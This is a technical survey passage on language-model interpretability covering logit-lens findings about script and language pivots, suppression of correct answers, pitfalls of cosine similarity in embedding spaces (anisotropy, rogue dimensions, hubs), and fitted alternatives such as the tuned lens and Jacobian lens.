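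The vocabulary may partly explain this. Newer tokenizers such as Llama-3's split Devanagari characters into bytes, which are unreadable on their own, while many Latin syllables are ordinary tokens. If an activation encodes how a word sounds, the closest readable tokens may be Latin ones. But the Latin pieces also appeared first in Llama-2-13B, which has single tokens for Devanagari characters.

Gurgurov and colleagues followed the readings with two interventions. First, they computed the difference between the average activations for Latin and non-Latin versions of the same sentences, and added it at every layer while the model was writing. This switched the script of the output and largely preserved its meaning. A direction computed this way from Hindi and Arabic also turned most output in other scripts, such as Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. The opposite direction led to different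 scripts for different languages, with Polish sometimes drifting towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic. Second, they copied the outputs of individual attention heads between prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying five heads throughout the generation switched the output from Latin to Devanagari every time. They found no similarly small group of heads that switched the output to Latin.

These experiments confirm that models control script separately from content and that Latin has a special status, but not that transliteration has to go through a Latin spelling. Testing that would require removing the Latin pieces from the middle of the computation and checking whether the model could still write the word in Devanagari.

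Researchers have also looked for a programming language that plays the role of English in models trained on code. According to Diera and colleagues, Kargaran and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens and a similarity measure to two such models and concluded that English was the pivot there too. They also concluded that C# was the programming language most similar to the others and Python the least. Diera and colleagues checked such similarity comparisons in three code models and found two problems. Even at the most favourable layer, random pairs of programs had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 or more, a sign of anisotropy. Average program length also ranged from about 280 characters for Python solutions to 1,700 for Rust. At some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language's similarity to English correlated almost perfectly with its average program length, with a rank correlation of up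 to 0.96 in absolute value.

After Diera and colleagues corrected for both problems, no programming language was central to all the others, and scripting languages were closer to English than C and its relatives were. They also mapped pairs of languages into the vector space of a third and tested how well this preserved matches between solutions to the same problem. Ruby and Python worked best as the third language for matching English descriptions to code, but no language stood out for matching code to code. They point out that they imposed the intermediate space themselves, so the results do not show what route the model takes. Their corrections apply to cosine similarities but not to the lens readings of English in code models, which remain open to the same two interpretations as Llama-2's.

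### Early guesses at frequent words

nostalgebraist's 2020 account of shallow guesses that later layers refine was based on a handful of passages. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, measured the same progression in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They cut paragraphs from the English Wikipedia at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first in more than 75 percent of texts, compared with about 33 percent at the output. The model's final choice was different in almost 80 percent of these cases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the early layers have gathered too little context to do better than propose common words, which later layers then replace.

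However, Gupta and colleagues took these readings with the tuned lens, which applies a linear map before the logit lens. Each layer has its own map, trained to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final output. When they used the plain logit lens, they found the opposite, with tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominating the early layers. They attribute this to the lens's failure to decode those layers. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand, so a more or less arbitrary reading will usually be one of them. The plain lens readings by Wendler and colleagues also show no sign of an early guess. In the first half of Llama-2's layers, the entropy was around 14 bits, close to the value of about 15 for a perfectly even spread over the vocabulary.

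The preference for common words in the early guesses could come largely from the tuned lens rather than the model. If an activation contains little information about the next token, a map trained to predict the output does best by using how common each token is, and it can store these frequencies in its own parameters. With a completely uninformative activation, it would rank the most common token first for every text. The measured 75 percent lies between this extreme and the 33 percent at the output, so the first layer must contain some useful information.

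Gupta and colleagues considered this possibility and argue that a bias in the map would show up at every layer. But a map for a later layer has more information to work with, so it has less need to fall back on frequencies. They also found that the average probabilities the tuned lens gave to tokens in early layers matched the averages at the output, but an uninformed map would learn to produce the same match. Their best evidence comes from a tuned lens they retrained for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, which is harder to explain as a product of the training. However, they changed the influence of only one token, and the map cannot adjust each token's score independently. If the output vectors of "the" and "of" point in similar directions, learning to promote "of" will also promote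 "the". A more decisive control would fit the map to activations shuffled between texts and measure how much its readings differ from the original ones.

The same doubt applies to another of their results. When the model's output was a determiner such as "the" or "a", that token first ranked top at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. If the lens ranked "the" first by default, it would match the output at every layer whenever the output was "the".

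The evidence that models revise their predictions late is better, because some of it does not involve common words. For three-token factual answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. This makes sense if harder predictions take more layers, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, found late revision in GPT-2 with the plain lens. Each question came with three or five documents, one of which contained the answer. After first becoming the top prediction, the correct token took the most layers to settle when that document was in the middle. This was a preliminary experiment on a small model.

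Gupta and colleagues also ran an intervention that did not depend on any lens. They took the activation at the answer position of a sentiment question, to be answered "positive" or "negative", and copied it into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter if they copied the activation at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they copied it after a certain point in the network. The model therefore seems to determine what kind of answer to give before the last layers. This supports their account of multiple-choice questions, in which the permitted options reach the top ranks first and the model chooses among them later, but it does not show whether the first layer predicts "the".

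### A correct answer that disappears

Language models often fail to count the letters in a word. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models compute the right number but their last layers suppress it. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers divided evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Most of the models did little better than the 33 percent expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama gave each of the three numbers about equally often.

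The evidence that the answer is present comes from linear probes. For each letter, the researchers trained a probe to predict how often it occurred in a word, and tested the probe on words left out of its training. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80 percent in most layers of all the models, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80 percent. But each probe was trained for a particular letter, so it could succeed if the activation encoded the word's spelling in general. The probes therefore don't show that the model had picked out the count of the letter in the question, which it would need to do to work out the answer.

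The evidence for suppression comes from the logit lens. Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly and calculated the gap between two probabilities at each layer:

gap = P(the answer the model gave) − P(the correct answer)

The gap grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, about 4 percentage points of suppression were attributed to the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer, 9 to the attention heads of the last layer and 8 to its feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the suppression came from the last feed-forward block, at about 7.5 points. The results varied a great deal between prompts, but larger and instruction-tuned models had similar profiles.

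This measure would probably grow even without suppression. The researchers selected prompts with wrong answers, so the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers has to be positive at the output. At earlier layers, the lens may give both answers low probabilities, so the gap is close to zero whichever is higher. Suppose the last layer raises the wrong answer from 5 to 55 percent and the correct answer from 4 to 30 percent. The gap grows from 1 to 25 points even though the correct answer has become more than seven times as likely. The difference between the two logits would be a better measure, since it does not depend on how much probability the other tokens receive. Datta and colleagues use a logit difference in their patching experiments but not for these readings.

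The last layers may instead promote "1" whatever the correct answer is. That would lower the score of the correct answer relative to "1" when the answer is 2 or 3, and help the model when it is 1. Datta and colleagues describe the late layers as amplifying a crude answering strategy. Repeating the measurement on prompts that the model answers correctly could distinguish this from suppression of the correct answer.

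They looked for confirmation by patching activations from a prompt into a version with a different word or letter, and measuring how far this restored the original answer. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently made the answer worse, by 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two prompts. They call this further evidence of suppression but acknowledge that patching is less precise here than the lens. The patching result also concerns an attention head, whereas the lens readings for Llama pointed to a feed-forward block. The probes and the patching both suggest that information about letters exists but doesn't reach the output intact. It remains unconfirmed that the last layers actively remove a finished answer. The direct test would be to switch off the suspected components and see whether the models count better.

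### Choosing where to intervene

Lens readings can be useful even when it is unclear what they show about the model's reasoning, because a classifier can exploit a regularity in them without anyone knowing its cause. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct, using features of the readings at every layer, such as the entropy and the rank of the token the model eventually chose. Across six models, the classifier was right 73 to 78 percent of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 57 to 74 percent of the time, and the improvement ranged from 4 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B to 19 for Llama-2-13B. For the three Llama models, features from the tuned lens worked about as well.

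In research into how a model works, such readings are mainly useful for finding layers and positions worth testing. The lens can read every layer and position from a single run of the model, whereas patching needs a new run for each place tested. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses both to study translation between languages with different word orders. It follows the predictions with the lens and locates the information behind them with patching.

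Gupta and colleagues checked how well this works by using the tuned lens to estimate the layer at which all the permitted options had reached the top ranks, then comparing it with the layer at which patching began to change the type of answer. The two layers agreed well in three of the four models. In Llama-3-8B, the estimate was too late, partly because "neutral" ranked among the top tokens for sentiment questions even though it was not one of the options.

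Testing only the layers that a lens picks out can also miss important heads. Gurgurov and colleagues looked for Latin pieces in the last ten layers of each model, where the pieces had been clearest in their first examples. Four of the five heads that switched Llama-3.1-8B's script are in those layers. The fifth, which seemed particularly important, is in layer 20, and they found it because they had patched the heads in every layer.

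## Measurements of the vector space: why unrelated vectors look close

Diera and colleagues found that random pairs of programs had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 or more in the code models they tested, so a score of 0.74 in those models is not evidence that two programs are related. Several properties of a model's vector space can raise the scores of unrelated vectors or fill a neighbour list with irrelevant entries.

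### A shared offset

The simplest of these properties is a component that all the vectors share. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) each have length √101, and their dot product is 100, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the shared part (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

An offset can also change which neighbour comes first. Suppose the activation is (10, 3, 0) and the references are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 3, 1). The second reference wins, with a cosine of 0.995 against 0.982. Without the offset, the first reference points in exactly the same direction as the activation and wins with 1 against 0.95. In general, if the offset o is long and at right angles to the remaining parts x and y, then

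cos(o + x, o + y) ≈ 1 − ‖x − y‖² / (2‖o‖²)

When vectors share a large offset, cosine similarity ranks reference vectors by the distance between the parts left after subtracting that offset. The lengths of those parts therefore affect the ranking, even though people often choose cosine similarity because it doesn't depend on length.

The usual measure of anisotropy goes back to Ethayarajh (2019). It is the average cosine similarity of n randomly chosen pairs of vectors:

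A = (cos(a₁, b₁) + cos(a₂, b₂) + … + cos(aₙ, bₙ)) / n

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimated the average cosine similarity between token vectors from 500,000 random pairs of tokens in Wikipedia articles. The average was 0.885 in the last layer of the small GPT-2 model and 0.981 in the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another model from 2019. For Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, the averages were 0.13 and 0.10.

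Newer models are less extreme, but their vectors still share a direction. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen models using one vector per sentence. The table gives results for six of them. The last two were trained specifically to compare sentences.

| Model | Sentence vector | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the most variable entry |
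|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | average over tokens | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | last token | 0.753 | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | last token | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | last token | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-large | average over tokens | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | average over tokens | 0.016 | 0.3% |

GPT-2's figure is not quite comparable with those of Qwen and Mistral, because averaging over tokens cancels many of the differences between sentences and keeps the offset. Still, the table shows that the same cosine similarity means different things in different models. For example, 0.6 is clearly above average for Mistral-7B, ordinary for Qwen2.5-7B and low for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

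In Sentence-T5-base, random pairs of token vectors have a mean cosine of about 0.8. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found that adding the token "lucrarea" several times to one sentence of a pair moved the pair's similarity towards that mean, whatever the sentences meant. They identified 868 such "sticky" tokens in 40 models.

A high average does not necessarily make a neighbour list unreliable, though. E5-large has a mean cosine of 0.696, yet Parupudi found that cosine similarity ranked sentence pairs about as well as any of eighteen alternatives in models like it. A ranking depends on the differences between scores, which can be informative even if every score is high. The last column of the table turned out to be a better warning sign than the mean.

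### A few entries that dominate

The cosine similarity of two vectors is a sum with one term per entry:

cos(a, b) = a₁b₁/(‖a‖‖b‖) + a₂b₂/(‖a‖‖b‖) + … + aₙbₙ/(‖a‖‖b‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each term over their random pairs to measure how much each entry, or dimension, contributed to the anisotropy. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would account for 0.13 percent. In the last layer of GPT-2, the top three accounted for 76, 13 and 8 percent. A single dimension accounted for 88 percent in layer 11 of BERT and 99.6 percent in layer 11 of XLNet. They called these dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions". The one in XLNet's last layer had an average value of 180, while the other dimensions averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

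A dimension with a large but constant value mainly acts as an offset. One that averages zero but varies widely hardly affects the mean cosine, but it can determine which vectors are neighbours. Timkey and van Schijndel measured this second effect by removing the top dimensions and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. With one dimension removed, the new cosines explained only 5 percent of the variance of the old ones in layer 11 of BERT and 3 percent in the last layer of XLNet. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82 percent with one dimension removed and 23 percent with three removed. In GPT-2's embedding table, they still explained more than 99 percent with three removed. Neighbour lists from the late layers of these models therefore depend largely on one to three of the 768 dimensions, and Euclidean distance had the same problem.

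The model may depend on these dimensions much less. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predictions barely changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. According to Parupudi, Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that removing outlier dimensions harmed BERT.

The rogue values were especially distinctive for full stops and the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had a mean cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. This fits the attention sinks discussed earlier, since models often store a very long vector at the first position. If a reference set includes these first-position activations, they will look nearly identical whatever the words are.

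There is an apparent conflict here with the point that individual entries have no meaning of their own. Rotating XLNet's vectors could spread the value of 180 over all 768 entries. No dimension would then stand out, but every cosine would be the same as before. What matters for the cosines is therefore that one direction dominates, whether or not it coincides with a single entry. (In practice it often does, perhaps because the learned factors in the normalisation act on each entry separately.)

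### Hubs

Some vectors appear in neighbour lists far more often than average. Let Nₖ(x) be the number of vectors that have x among their k nearest neighbours. If we search a set for the neighbours of its own members, Nₖ averages exactly k. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) sets k to 10 and counts x as a hub if N₁₀(x) is at least 100.

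Hubs are common when vectors have many dimensions. Suppose the entries of each vector are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With d dimensions, the expected squared distance between two such vectors is 2d. For d = 300, the typical distance is √600 ≈ 24.5, with a standard deviation of only about 1, so almost all pairs of vectors are about equally far apart. This is called the concentration of distances. But a vector at the centre is only about √300 ≈ 17.3 from each of the others, so it would be the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them, although it resembles none in particular. The glitch tokens near the average of GPT-J's embedding table were an example.

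Nielsen and colleagues use the term "nuisance hubs" for hubs that arise in this way, and distinguish them from the hubs in a model's own predictions. They ran 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections through five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and listed the ten most probable next tokens for each passage. In every model, at least one token appeared in more than 10,000 of the 50,000 lists. The top hubs were commas, full stops, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and".

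These hubs are reasonable guesses. For Pythia, the number of lists in which a hub appeared had a rank correlation of 0.71 with its frequency in the collection the passages came from, but only 0.25 with its frequency in a collection of books, so the model was adjusting to the type of text. Pythia's first choice was right 39 percent of the time when it was a hub, compared with 28 percent when it was another token. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that probabilities do not concentrate as distances do, unless the model's predictions become nearly uniform.

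The hubs made much less sense in comparisons that the model does not make. When the researchers compared the last-layer activations of whole passages, the hubs were neighbours of passages on unrelated subjects. When they compared the rows of the unembedding matrix by Euclidean distance, one token in Llama-3-8B was among the ten nearest neighbours of 75,630 others. Llama's top hubs were strings of code punctuation and long runs of block characters. Dividing each row by its length, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity, reduced the largest count to 9,633. In OLMo-7B it reduced the number of hubs from 182 to 2. Hubs that look alike may therefore have different causes in different models.

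LatentLens compares activations with other activations, so it resembles the comparison of passages. Feucht and colleagues had to filter out blank neighbours, which may have been hubs, but they did not count how often each one appeared. The logit lens compares activations with the output vectors, as the model does, but the model makes this comparison only at the final layer, while the lens also makes it in the middle layers. A comma at the top of the readout is usually a sensible guess at the output, but is therefore not necessarily one in a middle layer.

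### Word frequency

Token frequency affects similarity even when no single vector is a hub. Rare tokens tend to end up too close together for the same reason as tokens that never occur. They are seldom the correct answer, so training keeps moving their output vectors in a similar direction, away from the offset that the activations share. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* describes earlier research that found that rare tokens cluster regardless of their meaning or grammar. The nearest neighbours of a rare word may therefore simply be other rare words.

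*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) also tests a change to training, which shares part of the training signal for each correct token with tokens that have similar grammatical roles. In a small model trained on 10 million words, this reduced both anisotropy and the model's preference for sentences with frequent words. The result suggests that the two are connected, but other researchers trace anisotropy to the way attention learns.

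For common words in context, cosine has the opposite bias and makes uses with the same meaning look less similar. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the predicted cosine by about 0.01, after controlling for the word's number of senses, whether both uses had the same form and whether the word was a noun. A word a thousand times as common would have a predicted cosine about 0.1 lower. The number of senses had no significant effect. The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation, but accepting only neighbours above a fixed cosine would wrongly reject more matches for common words than for rare ones.

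### The same predictions with different angles

So far the angles themselves have been treated as facts about the model. A more basic objection is that a model's predictions do not determine them. Suppose the final activation is (2, 1), "Paris" has the output vector (1, 1) and "Rome" has (1, −1). The logits are 3 and 1, and the two output vectors are at right angles. Now divide the first entry of the activation by 3 and multiply the first entry of each output vector by 3:

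| | Activation | Paris | Rome | Logits | cos(Paris, Rome) | cos(activation, Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| After | (0.67, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.79 |

The predictions are identical, but "Paris" and "Rome" have gone from unrelated to very similar. The same works with any invertible matrix M. If we multiply every final activation h by M and every output vector w by the transpose of M's inverse, each dot product stays the same:

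(M⁻ᵀw) · (Mh) = w · h

Adding the same vector to every output vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits equally. But adding (10, 0) to the original vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" raises their cosine from 0 to 0.98.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) examines this problem in recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, stretching any dimension of the user vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the item vectors does not make the solution worse. In one extreme case, a permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five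 groups, reasonable scalings produced very different patterns of similarity.

If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change the cosines. But the penalty then determines those cosines, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones for measuring meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks.

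*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training is at fault, not the cosine. If all vectors must have length 1, dimensions can't be stretched freely, and one minus the cosine equals half the squared distance. This is a good argument for models trained with that constraint, but normalising afterwards does not remove the ambiguity from vectors trained with an unconstrained dot product. In the table above, scaling all the output vectors to length 1 would leave the cosines at 0 and 0.8.

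How much of this freedom exists in a transformer depends on where one reads the vectors. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about a model should hold in every version of the network that computes the same function. One could try to create such a version by multiplying the whole residual stream by a matrix M and adjusting every layer to compensate. The layers' weight matrices could absorb any invertible M, but the normalisation divides each activation by its root mean square. To keep the function the same, M must therefore change the lengths of all vectors by the same factor, which leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and these don't change cosines.

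Cosines between activations in the residual stream are therefore fairly well defined. One exception is that adding the same constant to every entry of an activation could change its cosines without changing LayerNorm's output. In Parupudi's measurements, however, subtracting each vector's average entry made almost no difference to the rankings.

Inside an attention head, there is much more freedom to transform vectors without changing the model's output. The head compares queries with keys by dot product, and multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those products unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between two queries or two keys are not properties of the model's function. Current methods of encoding token position reduce this freedom but do not remove it.

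In models with separate input and output tables, the output vectors have the same ambiguity as the vectors in Steck's recommender systems. Doubling one of the final normalisation's learned factors and halving the matching entry of every output vector leaves the predictions unchanged. Multiplying the factors into the unembedding matrix before comparing tokens removes this ambiguity, and subtracting the average output vector removes any common shift. Using one table for both input and output further limits how the vectors can be rescaled, because rescaling the table would also change the model's starting vectors.

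In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, chosen so that attributes that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a change of coordinates that subtracts a constant vector from the output vectors, multiplies them by a matrix A, and multiplies the final activations by the inverse transpose of A. The ordinary dot product of the transformed output vectors and activations then gives the same predictions as before.

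One can make angles between output vectors independent of the original coordinates by using the inverse of their covariance matrix C, which records how the entries vary together:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

Stretching a direction increases the variance along it, and the inverse covariance cancels the stretch. However, this gives every direction equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise. It also defines similarity from the output table, so it is a less natural choice for activations in the middle of the model.

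### Corrections and what they cost

Centring subtracts the average vector before the comparison, which removes any constant offset, including any vector someone might have added to all the activations. Timkey and van Schijndel tested it on 4,577 pairs of words whose similarity people had rated. Centring brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much. The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. If those texts are all about medicine, centring removes part of what makes an activation medical. Including first-position tokens can also distort the average, because their vectors may be extremely long.

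Standardising also divides each entry by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If a rogue dimension has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 20, standardising turns a value of 200 into 1, the same as any other entry one standard deviation above its mean. Standardising was the most successful correction in the test with human ratings, and it failed to help only in BERT's early layers. It made the late layers match the ratings about as well as the middle layers, so the late layers' apparent loss of word meaning had largely come from how researchers measured similarity. The test used word vectors averaged over 200 to 500 sentences, so a single activation may benefit less. Standardising can also amplify entries that barely vary and contain mostly noise, and rotating the vectors first would change its results.

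One can also remove the directions along which the vectors vary most, instead of treating entries separately. Parupudi tested this in nine models with highly concentrated variance. Removing the top ten directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and human labels from 0.324 to 0.417 across seven datasets of sentence pairs. Removing ten random directions had little effect, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. In the ten models with more evenly spread variance, removing the top directions lowered the correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions contained useful information.

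Rank-based measures compare the order of the vectors' entries, without adjusting the vectors first. The vectors (180, 3, 1, 2) and (180, 1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 0.9999 because their first entry is so much larger than the rest. Replacing the entries with their ranks gives (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), whose correlation is only 0.2. Parupudi found that rank correlation beat cosine similarity by 0.053 on average in the nine concentrated models. Measures that add up absolute differences also did better than cosine, while Euclidean distance did slightly worse and the raw dot product much worse. In the other ten models, no alternative helped noticeably. The gain from the best alternative had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in the most variable entry, but only 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs, the usual measure of anisotropy.

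Ranks discard the size of the differences between entries. An entry of 3.01 ranks above one of 3.00 just as it ranks above one of 0.2, so small random fluctuations can affect the result. Ranks also depend on the choice of coordinates, as standardised values do. Parupudi's tests compared short, mostly English sentences and did not measure which method finds the best token for a single activation, which is what a reader of neighbour lists needs to know.

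None of these corrections is aimed specifically at hubs. Nielsen and colleagues list about a dozen methods that are, and recommend them for comparisons the model does not make itself. One of these, cross-domain similarity local scaling, doubles the cosine and subtracts each vector's average similarity to its own nearest neighbours:

score(a, b) = 2 cos(a, b) − r(a) − r(b)

Suppose an activation has a cosine of 0.70 with a blank token and 0.65 with "roof", and the blank token averages 0.68 with its nearest neighbours while "roof" averages 0.50. Leaving out r(a), which is the same for both, the blank token scores 0.72 and "roof" scores 0.80, so the correction ranks "roof" first. But it would also lower the score of "sky" in a collection of outdoor photographs, where many image patches do show sky. If applied to a model's predictions, it would lower the scores of "the" and "and" even in the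 many places where they are good guesses.

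## Comparison with lenses fitted to the model

Centring and standardising use averages from other texts to correct a comparison between vectors. Researchers can correct the logit lens in a similar way by estimating, for each layer of a particular model, a map from that layer's activations to the last layer's coordinates. They then apply the logit lens to the converted activations. Two of these fitted lenses, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, help show what the plain logit lens misses.

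### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 because the logit lens had failed on several models released after GPT-2. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. nostalgebraist had run into the same problem in 2021 and tried passing activations through the model's last layer before reading them, which helped only partly. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the logit lens's top token was often the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible next token, in more than half the layers.

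Readable lists could still be biased. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits. Each bit stands for a factor of two, so the lens gave the tokens the model tends to produce 16 to 32 times too little probability, as a geometric average. These models date from 2021 and 2022, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models, but they do show that the logit lens can work on one model and fail on another with a very similar design.

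Belrose and colleagues attribute much of the logit lens's unreliability to representational drift, in which a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. Suppose the middle layers store "Paris" along (1, 0) and later layers turn this into (0, 1). If the output vectors are (0, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 0) for "Rome", the logit lens will read a middle-layer "Paris" as "Rome".

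"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured how representations drift between layers by comparing the covariance matrices of the activations at each pair of layers in Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With these removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between the layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, which is the only layer the unembedding matrix was trained to decode.

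The tuned lens adds a matrix A and a constant vector b, both specific to the layer:

softmax(W_U · norm(A h + b))

The constant represents what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix A changes the coordinates. For the largest GPT-2, A would hold 1,600 × 1,600 numbers, or about 2.6 million, whereas giving each layer its own unembedding matrix would take 80 million numbers per layer.

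Training starts from the plain logit lens, with A as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The procedure runs the model on ordinary text and adjusts A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. They needed no labels. Because the target is the model's own output, learning facts the model lacks doesn't help the map reduce the divergence, but predicting what the later layers will compute does.

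On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers. Performance dropped more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the drop and similarity. This supports the idea that the maps correct for drift. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

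Some studies do not need a tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no questions in which replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made no significant difference to the results.

### The Jacobian lens

Another way to fit the map is to calculate how small changes in an intermediate activation would affect the model's final vector. Anthropic published this method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A derivative is the change in one number per unit of a very small change in another. For vectors with d entries, there are d × d derivatives of the final vector with respect to the intermediate one, and the Jacobian is the matrix that contains them.

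The Anthropic researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material similar to its training data. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change to the activation at position t would affect the final vector at t and at each later position t′. They then averaged over texts and positions:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

(In practice, they used the vectors just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier.) To read an activation, they multiplied it by J and applied the usual final steps:

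softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

A derivative from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it uses that word in that text. Averaging leaves mainly the general tendency in J. Averaging also keeps the lens simple, since one matrix per layer works for every text.

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix. At a single position, the final vector is h plus F, the sum of what the remaining layers add. Its derivative with respect to h is therefore the identity plus the derivative of F, which the logit lens leaves out.

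The earlier toy model with a fourth entry shows what the extra term can do. The logit lens gave "Paris" and "Rome" equal scores for the activation (2, 2, 1, 3), but a neuron in the next layer added the fourth entry to the first whenever the fourth was positive. If the fourth entry is positive in half of all texts, the average derivative is 0.5. Multiplying by J then gives (3.5, 2, 1, 3), and "Paris" leads "Rome" by 52 to 29 percent. But if the fourth entry is −3, multiplying by J gives (0.5, 2, 1, −3), and "Rome" leads by 49 to 22 percent. This lead is wrong, because the neuron stays off in that text and the two cities remain tied. A tuned lens could get both cases right by also adding a constant 1.5 to the first entry, provided the fourth entry was always 3 or −3.

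A tuned lens can also show an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose one entry of an activation stands for "Mars" and another for "red", and a later layer adds (−3, 4) whenever the "Mars" entry exceeds 1. The activation (3, 0) becomes (0, 4), and the model outputs "red". The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it learns to map (3, 0) to (0, 4) and shows "red" before the later layer acts. A tiny change to the 3 doesn't affect whether that layer acts, so the Jacobian lens still shows "Mars".

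Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives much the same explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He argues that a very small change cannot trigger further processing, so the Jacobian lens shows only what the activation contains. The "Paris" example suggests that this is too strong, because its fourth entry promotes "Paris" only through something a later layer does, and the derivative includes that effect.

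Nanda also points out that much of the measured improvement over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear a few words later. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the Jacobian lens that counted only effects at the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens, although the researchers found that these versions gave noticeably better readings in earlier layers.

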